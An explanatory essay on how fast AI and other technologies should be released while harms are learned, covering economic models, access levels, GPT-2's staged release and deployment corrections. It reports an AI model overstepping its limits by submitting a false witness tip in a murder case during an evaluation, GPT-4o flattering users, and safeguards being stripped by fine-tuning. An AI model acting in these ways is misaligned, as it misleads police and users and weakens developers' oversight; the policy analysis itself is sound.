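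The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had anticipated several ways the model could do damage on a live website but missed this one.

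Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it until then because their website, which had a record of the tip, had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. They nonetheless called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

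Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair here, since a spam filter kept the tip from reaching a detective, but Anthropic found the tip too late to have stopped an investigation if one had followed. The delay would also matter in a staged release. If a product's users double every month, it has more than five times as many after 72 days, so a developer that took this long to notice a harm in one stage could already be two stages further on.

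## How fast should a technology spread while its harms are still being learned?

A developer can widen access slowly enough for its monitoring to keep up, but people then go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first in decisions about whether to preserve wild land.

### Option value

Suppose a government can develop a tract of wild land now or decide later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people would value the land if it stayed wild. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article published the same year, argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting in such a case. Analysts often replace each uncertain benefit with its average, as if the government had to settle the later decision today. But a government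 that waits can use what it learns to choose. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for it. Applied to a technology, with R for the later value of releasing it and N for the later value of not releasing it, the formula is:

option value = E[max(R, N)] − max(E[R], E[N])

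E is a probability-weighted average. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then takes the better course. The second term is the result for someone who has to choose using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

The OECD notes that the argument for delay requires a chance to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If no new information is coming, delay only postpones the benefits. A positive option value does not always justify waiting, either. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action may still be worth taking: "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people then weigh against the costs as usual.

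### An illustration

The figures in this example are invented. A fully released technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.3, it also does harm of 40 in each period, making each period worth −30. The average value of full release is therefore 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 per period. The developer counts everyone's gains and losses as its own.

If the developer releases the technology to everyone and cannot withdraw it, it loses 4 on average. Suppose instead that a full release reveals by the end of the first period whether the technology is harmful, and that the developer can then withdraw it at a loss of C. The developer still loses 2 on average in the first period, but in the second it gains 10 if the technology is harmless and loses only C if it is harmful.

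A more cautious developer starts with one-tenth of the users. It loses only 0.2 on average in the first period, learns whether the technology is harmful with probability *q*, and can end the trial without further loss. If it finds that the technology is harmless, it releases the technology to everyone. If it finds harm or learns nothing, it stops.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
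|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable full release | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Full release that can be withdrawn | −2 | 7 − 0.3C | 5 − 0.3C |
| One-tenth release, then a decision | −0.2 | 7*q* | −0.2 + 7*q* |

The 7 in the bottom row is the option value. Someone who knows the truth before the second period has a 0.7 chance of gaining 10 and otherwise stops, for an average gain of 7. Without that knowledge, they would have only the averages to go on, so they would not release the technology and would gain nothing.

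A staged release is better than a full release with the option of withdrawal if *q*, the probability that the small release reveals the truth, is greater than (5.2 − 0.3C) ÷ 7, where C is the cost of withdrawal. This threshold is 0.74 if withdrawal is free and 0.31 if it costs 10. Once C passes about 17, full release is worse than no release, and the small trial is worthwhile if it has at least a 3 per cent chance of revealing the truth.

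So releasing a technology in stages is worthwhile when small releases are informative or withdrawal is hard. C is what Collingridge called control cost, and it rises as a technology becomes entrenched. A developer has less reason to start small if it could easily withdraw its product and would actually do so.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give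 up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

People in the model learn about the risk only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add more as confidence grows.

In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology cannot stop using it. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The table shows the results of their formula for two growth rates of the new technology.

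| Years without a disaster | Remaining probability of one | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Part of this slowness comes from the assumption that the two technologies start out equally productive, which leaves little to gain from switching early.

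A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the damage in a stuck sector grows along with the technology, forever. At the 4 per cent discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use, a net loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

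The case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that stuck sectors stay stuck forever. Countries did eventually give up CFCs, though slowly. If stuck sectors could also give up a harmful technology after a few decades, the case for delay would be weaker and the penalty for fast growth much smaller.

In the model, private firms adopt too early because they ignore some of the damage to others. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman consider letting low-damage sectors choose freely while barring the others until a set date, and prove that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone. Such a rule requires regulators to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

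### Gans: learning through use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) presents a two-period model in which people can discover that a technology is harmful only if some of them use it. The probability of discovering the harm before the second period equals the share of possible users who adopt the technology in the first. If 30 per cent adopt a harmful technology, there is a 30 per cent chance of discovering the harm in time for the second period.

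Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table gives his results for how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption. An optimist here is a planner who, on present knowledge, expects the technology to do more good than harm, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
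| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

When adoption can be reversed, early use gives the planner information to act on. In the illustration, the planner is pessimistic and expects a period of full release to lose 2 on average. Yet a full release that can be withdrawn without loss is worth 5, because the planner learns the truth after at most one bad period and can then end a harmful release. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, states that "the precautionary argument is turned on its head".

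When adoption can't be reversed, a planner has to weigh what it can learn from early use against the risk of being stuck with a harmful technology. Suppose the probability of harm in the illustration were 0.2 instead of 0.3. A planner who could not learn would release the technology to everyone at once, but under Gans's assumptions, one who learns from use does better to start with two-thirds of users. At 0.26, a planner who could not learn would release it to nobody, while one who learns from use does best to start with just under half. At 0.3, the risk of being stuck is too great, and even a planner who can learn does best not to start.

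A small trial does badly in this model. A one-tenth release would reveal that a harmful technology is harmful only one time in ten. If no harm appeared, the planner's estimate of the probability of harm would fall from 30 per cent to 28 per cent, still above the 25 per cent at which a full release breaks even. The planner would stop whether or not harm appeared, so the trial would lose 0.2 without affecting the decision.

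Gans's practical advice is more cautious than this. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), an article for general readers, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. This is close to staged release, but it makes sense only if small experiments reveal more than his model allows.

### Does knowledge come from time or from use?

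The disagreement stems from different assumptions about where information comes from. In the illustration, the developer could also release nothing in the first period, study the technology in a laboratory, and discover the truth with probability *w*. This choice is worth 7*w*. A one-tenth release is better only if *q* exceeds *w* by about 0.03, which is enough to make up for the harm the trial may do. Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn nothing from using the technology that they would not learn by waiting, so a trial has no value as a source of information. In Gans's model, waiting has no informational value because *w* is zero.

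How much each assumption affects the best speed of adoption depends on how reversible adoption is. If it were fully reversible, Acemoglu and Lensman's reason for delay would disappear, because sectors could switch back as soon as a disaster struck.

Neither model describes staged release well. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend gradual adoption, but in their model the early sectors go first because they have the least to lose, and nobody learns from those sectors' experience. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave this for future work. In Gans's model people do learn from early users, but only in proportion to their number. For rare harms to individuals, this assumption greatly understates what a limited release can reveal, because once a release is large enough to make a case almost certain, adding users hardly improves the chance of seeing one. For harms that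 exist only at scale, the assumption may overstate what small trials can reveal.

Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs, building materials and other products that behave much the same outside the laboratory, but he doubts that they can predict how people will respond to a new social media algorithm. This seems right, and it suggests that no single speed suits a whole technology. A developer might reasonably finish laboratory tests before releasing a chatbot feature that could help people make weapons, but it might only learn how the same chatbot affects homework by letting some schools use it.

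Environmental economists had the same argument forty years earlier. Fisher and Hanemann were answering A. Myrick Freeman, who had considered a situation in which people could learn the consequences of development only by developing. They agreed that this situation strengthens the case for some development, but thought it was uncommon. An oil company has to drill to find out whether the seabed holds oil, whereas biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land they grow on. Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development is needed to obtain the information. If one exploratory well is enough, the need to learn justifies drilling only that well.

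### Koh and Sanguanmoo: a regulator who knows less than the firm

Both models so far assume that the planner has all the available information. In practice, the company developing a technology usually learns first and has reasons to keep bad news to itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) start from this problem in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their model, the firm learns privately as it develops the technology, and it can't undo development. It wants to develop the technology further than the regulator would on the same evidence, perhaps because it does not bear all the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn, or whether it will learn anything, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

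Under the best rule, the firm pays a fixed fee to take part, pays no further tax as it develops the technology, and must stop when it reaches a hard quota.

Suppose the firm in the illustration bears only half the harm, 20 instead of 40. It gains from continuing as long as it thinks the probability of harm is below 50 per cent, while society gains only if the probability is below 25 per cent. If the firm discovers that the probability is 60 per cent, it will stop on its own, as society would want. Below the quota, then, the regulator can leave the firm to respond to what it finds. A tax that rose with each step might make the firm stop for reasons unrelated to danger.

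The quota deals with news that is good enough for a firm to continue but not good enough for society to want it to. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. A firm that thinks the probability of harm is 40 per cent will continue when society would want it to stop. At 10 per cent, both would want to continue. The regulator cannot tell the two cases apart because the firm would claim 10 per cent in either. Without a quota, the regulator's possible losses can be unlimited in some versions of the model. Learning is worst for the regulator when bad news might arrive at any time and its absence keeps the firm just confident enough to continue. Technologies with rare and extreme harms produce this kind of evidence.

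A quota also stops some technologies that should spread further. Koh and Sanguanmoo reduce this loss by letting the quota change, but only as the regulator's own beliefs change. This makes the regulator's expertise valuable, because a regulator that gets all its information from the company has no good grounds for changing the quota.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their quota to a regulatory sandbox. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, which let financial companies test products under supervision with temporary relief from some rules. By the early 2020s, more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes. The comparison is only partly accurate, because a real sandbox mainly relaxes existing rules for those inside it, while the quota's benefit comes from what it forbids. A government that opened a sandbox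 without limiting products outside it would miss the more important part of the quota.

Setting the quota is also difficult. The regulator calculates it from an initial probability of harm and from estimates of how much the technology could help or hurt. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposal protects the regulator against not knowing what the firm will learn, but not against ignorance in Collingridge's sense, where nobody can list the possible outcomes.

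### Replies from 2026

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model how people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which cannot be undone, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may be scaled up in each period, which changes as information comes in. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If a firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it does so to keep its options open, and the paper proves that society is no worse off as a result.

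The two kinds of learning may also depend on each other. A side effect might show up only after many people have used a product for many years. A short trial with many users and a long trial with few could both miss it, even if their results were combined.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. This matters for later correction because a company has little reason to respect a limit it expects the government to drop once the product is popular. But the proof assumes that the regulator pursues society's interest throughout, so it does not cover a government that gives in to lobbying by entrenched industries, as governments often have.

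In the same paper they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained from scaling is a fair point in favour of learning through use. The lack of significant harm is a weaker reason by their own earlier reasoning, since it can make a developer confident enough to continue when it should stop.

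Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to recommending staged release. They propose that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a sandbox trial, then use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw it. They find that taxes on expected harm fall short because people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what developers really expect. Gans, discussing an earlier version, points out that these trials can produce evidence without real adoption. Like the one-tenth release in the illustration, the proposal therefore depends on small trials being informative.

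The same reasoning can guide a single company buying AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment, a pilot and waiting. Rapid progress makes AI more valuable but does not necessarily make it wise to commit to this year's system. A pilot is worthwhile if the company learns something it can still use after the current model is out of date. The calculation covers only the company's own money, so it gives no reason to delay deployment for the sake of people outside the company.

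Time can also help reduce a danger that people already believe in. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, training more capable models and doing safety research. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a rival.

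In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without protection. To reach the ceiling, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, the work takes at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by up to 12. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep the danger within the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

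A developer can do safety research first and then follow the same development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power doubles every six months, starting later means it needs a smaller share of that power for development and can use the rest for further safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

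Gan's figures for the scenario are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI, rather than measurements. The productivity of safety research is the least certain figure. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a regulator that promised both a ceiling and a deadline today would not know whether it could keep both promises.

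## What control does an AI developer keep under each form of release?

An AI developer partly determines the cost of withdrawing a model when it decides how to release it, whereas economic models usually treat the cost of withdrawing a technology as given. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and people can use it only if they have the file or can access a computer that has it. The developer can alter or delete the copies on its own computers, but not copies that other people hold.

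*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. At the first, only the developer's staff can use the model. The next four are staged release, hosted access through an app or website, access through a programming interface (which lets customers build the model into their own products), and downloadable weights. At the sixth, the developer also publishes the training data and code, so other people can rebuild the model differently as well as run it.

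Staged release does not fit neatly on this scale because it describes the timing of access rather than its form. A developer can widen hosted access or publish weights in stages, but it can reverse a stage only when access is hosted. The table therefore leaves out staged release and combines the two kinds of hosted access.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | Levers that remain |
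|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Potentially every request and answer | Filters, rate limits, suspending a user, rollback and withdrawal |
| Selected partners | Researchers or companies that the developer has vetted | Every exchange if the developer hosts the model; otherwise mainly what the partner reports | All of the above if the developer hosts the model; otherwise mainly the contract |
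| Hosted access | Anyone who can open an account, or a vetted group of customers | Requests, answers and account activity, but not what people do with the answers | Filters, rate limits, suspending a customer, rollback and withdrawal |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, or anyone who uses a copy that another company hosts | Some downloads, and whatever users make public | For existing copies, little beyond the licence; the developer can still take down its own download page and withhold later versions |

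A filter blocks certain requests or answers, and a rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. Neither works on a copy of the model that the user controls and can modify. Vetting people before they download a model is also unreliable, according to Solaiman, because researchers share files within their own circles. Stability AI planned to host its image generator before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

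Many people may be unable to run a model for some time after its weights are published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it practical to use. Running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, even in a compressed form, took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. But people can rent such chips, and developers can train small models to imitate large ones. Some imitations of DeepSeek's reasoning model ran on a personal computer. If a developer relies on a model's size to limit misuse, other people can weaken that limit.

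### GPT-2, the first staged release

Staged release of AI models largely began with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained it in four sizes. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse, so it published the weights from smallest to largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the timetable.

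| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help people learn to detect it |
| August | 774 million | A report on social effects and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

Synced (2019) reported the last stage on 5 November, nearly nine months after the first.

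People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI could not watch them use it. Its staff instead read websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. They divided potential abusers into three groups: people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers.

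OpenAI found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the press coverage in February. This talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI found no large-scale misuse and no clear sign of anyone sharing malicious code. This is fair evidence about amateurs and spammers but weak evidence about governments, which do not plan their operations on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged this gap and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

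Four universities and institutes studied the model as OpenAI's partners, some through a secure interface and others with a copy provided under contract. The template contract required partners to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly because testers might fear losing access if they publicised embarrassing results.

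Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector recognised the largest model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9 per cent or better. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing, a website with a million human posts will get 50,000 false alarms.

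A survey at Cornell gave OpenAI a reason to release the largest version of GPT-2. People rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. OpenAI reasoned that releasing the largest model would add little danger, since it was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but a developer that always compares its next model with its last release can take a large risk in small steps, each of which looks harmless. OpenAI had also said in August that malicious use or a partner's findings might change its plan, but it didn't say how much misuse that would take.

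By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, other people could make the same model, and OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. Other developers had already released larger models, but OpenAI said it kept to its timetable to give the field one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

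In the GPT-2 report, Solaiman and her colleagues wrote that the staged release had given them confidence to publish the model, though they had found it hard to weigh harms against benefits in advance. They thought staging had mainly affected abusers with low or moderate skills. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had staged the release of its own model, Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned whether GPT-2 had deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release as a precedent, saying researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work.

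OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is a precedent for controlling a technology before its release, but not for correcting its effects afterward. OpenAI decided when each model would come out and could have withheld the larger ones indefinitely. If its staff had discovered a spam campaign in April that used the smallest model, however, they could have delayed the next release but could not have stopped the campaign.

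### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that a developer should consider more than which information to publish. Software is both information that people can read and copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Similarly, a laboratory that prints DNA to order can keep the printer and screen each order.

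Shevlane thinks that publishing only some of the information about a technology does not work well, because people who know enough to use it for good usually know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not use the model until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane also counts GPT-2's release as selective disclosure. Holding back the larger models weakened the useful abilities available to users along with the dangerous ones, and nothing prevented people from modifying the models they had.

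Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building their own version. For example, a user who can retrain a model can train away its refusals.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was Shevlane's main example. Customers reached it through an interface on OpenAI's computers. They could use the model freely for tasks such as picking out keywords, needed case-by-case approval for sensitive uses such as writing social media posts, and could not use it for spam. OpenAI discouraged open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only questions about mathematics. OpenAI could monitor what a customer's product sent to the model, so it could notice if such a chatbot began answering questions about politics.

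OpenAI has since reversed course and released a very open-ended chatbot of its own. Structured access lets a developer change the rules as it learns, which later correction requires, but the developer can loosen them as easily as tighten them.

A developer can try to keep similar control over models that run on the user's own hardware. Researchers have designed models that work only with a secret key, and others whose performance collapses if anyone alters the weights. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle, because the developer cannot see what happens on the user's computer and a determined user has unlimited time to break the protection.

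### Correcting a deployed model

Having the levers does not mean that a company will use them well in an emergency. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed a procedure from cybersecurity for developers that find a serious danger after release. They list five kinds of restriction:

- on users, by blocking some or by allowing only an approved list;
- on frequency, such as the number of requests per hour;
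- on the model's abilities, for example by filtering its answers or limiting how much it can do without supervision;
- on purposes, such as a ban on high-stakes uses;
- complete shutdown, which can extend to destroying the model.

The procedure has four stages. During preparation, the company works out what might go wrong, decides which signs will trigger a response and who has the authority to act, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. During monitoring, it tests the deployed model, looks for suspicious use, and follows outside reports. During execution, it restricts the model, alerts the authorities, and moves essential customers to their backups. During recovery, it repairs and retests the model, decides whether to restore service, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

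A hypothetical case shows how a developer might restrict a model after release. A company raises the number of requests that customers can make per hour. Users discover that this makes autonomous agents practical, and the agents become popular. Journalists then find that a political group is using them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and keeps it for several months while it traces the culprits and adds safeguards. It can act quickly because it had planned for users stretching the model's abilities, but it learned of the problem from a newspaper after the campaign had begun.

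O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some responses should be automatic, since a person cannot review a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. For other responses, they point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to halt production. Giving many people that power makes a warning less likely to be lost before it reaches senior management, but also makes unnecessary stops more likely.

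Companies already had some of these tools in 2023. OpenAI had blocked users in Italy, banned particular internet addresses and taken an inaccurate text detector offline. But O'Brien and colleagues did not know of tools that would be enough for a range of possible catastrophes. They were also unsure whether their procedure would help with slow social harms, which may never produce an incident that would trigger it. A company can much more easily define a trigger for a request to design a virus than for a gradual decline in students' writing.

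### The limits of hosted access

A developer can turn off a hosted model at any time, but the consequences get worse as customers build on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. If a hospital or power company has built a model into its work, a sudden shutdown could cause injuries. It could also send customers to a less careful competitor, which gives the developer a commercial reason to hesitate.

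O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that allow the developer to restrict the model and require customers in critical fields to maintain a backup. If customers comply, restricting the model will disrupt them less. A backup is expensive to maintain and seems useless until it is needed, so many customers will be tempted to neglect it. An earlier version of the model is the cheapest backup, but it does not help if it has the same fault as the current one.

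A developer can't recall answers its model has already given. OpenAI, for example, couldn't remove ChatGPT's invented cases from court files. If somebody gets the design for a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulates it, closing the account and retraining the model only stops other people from getting it in the same way.

A model's answers can even help other people reproduce it. Shevlane warned that users might train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and suggested limiting how many questions each user can ask. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this on a large scale through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Limiting each account does little to stop someone who can open thousands of them. The copied abilities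 remain in the imitators' models even if the American developer later removes them from its own.

A developer can also lose some control over a hosted model by letting customers fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning overrode a hosted model's safeguards, sometimes without the user intending it. A developer that discovers this can still withdraw the fine-tuning service.

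### What ends when a developer publishes the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the three abilities it needs to correct problems discovered later: seeing how people use their copies, stopping them from removing safeguards, and getting the copies back. Taking the file off the main hosting sites makes new copies harder to find but does not remove the ones people already have.

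The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weights model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An American developer judged that model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Safety training on a published model therefore offers little protection against a capable attacker, though it may protect ordinary users from accidents.

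There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. Publication allows outside scrutiny, and some research, including much of the work on how models function internally, requires the weights. It can also help with defence against misuse. Grover's developers found that their largest model recognised text from Grover models 92 per cent of the time, and argued for releasing such generators so that others could build detectors. OpenAI's researchers accepted part of this argument, but they detected GPT-2's text better with a different kind of model, one that does not generate text. To build detectors, researchers may therefore need samples of a generator's text more than the generator itself.

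Users who run a model locally also gain independence from the developer. They can keep sensitive data private and use the same version for as long as they like. A hosted model may change without notice, slow down when demand is high or be withdrawn. The developer's power to roll back a hosted model also creates a risk for customers, whose products may stop working overnight. A fixed copy also lets scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model.

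The broadest argument concerns the power of the few rich companies that can build the most capable models. Solaiman warns that if these companies also control all access, they will decide what the technology is for and whose values it reflects. They are mostly in Western countries, while people use their systems all over the world. The companies may also punish criticism, which is a particular problem if critics need their permission to study the model.

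Shevlane replies that publication spreads the freedom to use a model, but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Letting all of a town's residents download a face-recognition system gives them no power to decide whether the police or their landlords should use it. Wide availability may also help people who are already powerful, such as employers, who can put surveillance software on their employees' computers without employees being able to do the same to them. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies set the terms of access, and let outside researchers submit tools for the developer to run on the model.

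This is a good answer to the claim that publication is democratic. It is less convincing as a defence of current hosted access, because where no such body exists to set the terms, the public can neither use the models freely nor help decide how they are used. Researchers are also poorly placed to investigate a developer if their tools run only with its cooperation. The case for publication is strongest for models whose worst uses society could tolerate, since those uses will continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

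### Chinese models in American companies

Open weights can also become entrenched in the companies that adopt them. In November 2026 the chairmen of the two House committees reported that American firms, from start-ups to the largest corporations, were increasingly using Chinese open-weights models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen warned that if such models become entrenched, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

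This warning rests on a comparison with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called their equipment a threat in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Control failed despite the committee's early warning, so knowledge alone was not enough.

Replacing an AI model doesn't require anyone to climb a tower, as work on a radio mast does. The chairmen write in their foreword that replacing models built into other products "can take months of work", which is much less than several years. But a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product without disclosing where it came from. Finding all the copies may therefore be harder than removing them. If nobody knows which companies use the model, replacing it across an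 economy could still take years.

The dependence also gives the Chinese developers some influence, though not over copies companies already have. The chairmen note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An American company could keep running its old version but might lose access to improvements it had counted on for its products.

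The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weights models as a replacement. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A company with such a list could find out which models it would need to replace, though the list itself would not remove them.

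## What happened when AI developers tried to pull something back?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The company could see how people used the model, change its instructions and replace it for everyone at once. It later published an account of its mistakes, and journalists interviewed its staff, so outsiders know an unusual amount about how it used those powers.

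### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When somebody mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025).

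Users complained immediately. OpenAI watched early use for two days and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. The flattering version had been in general use for about four days.

Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using other versions. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely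 to come back to it daily.

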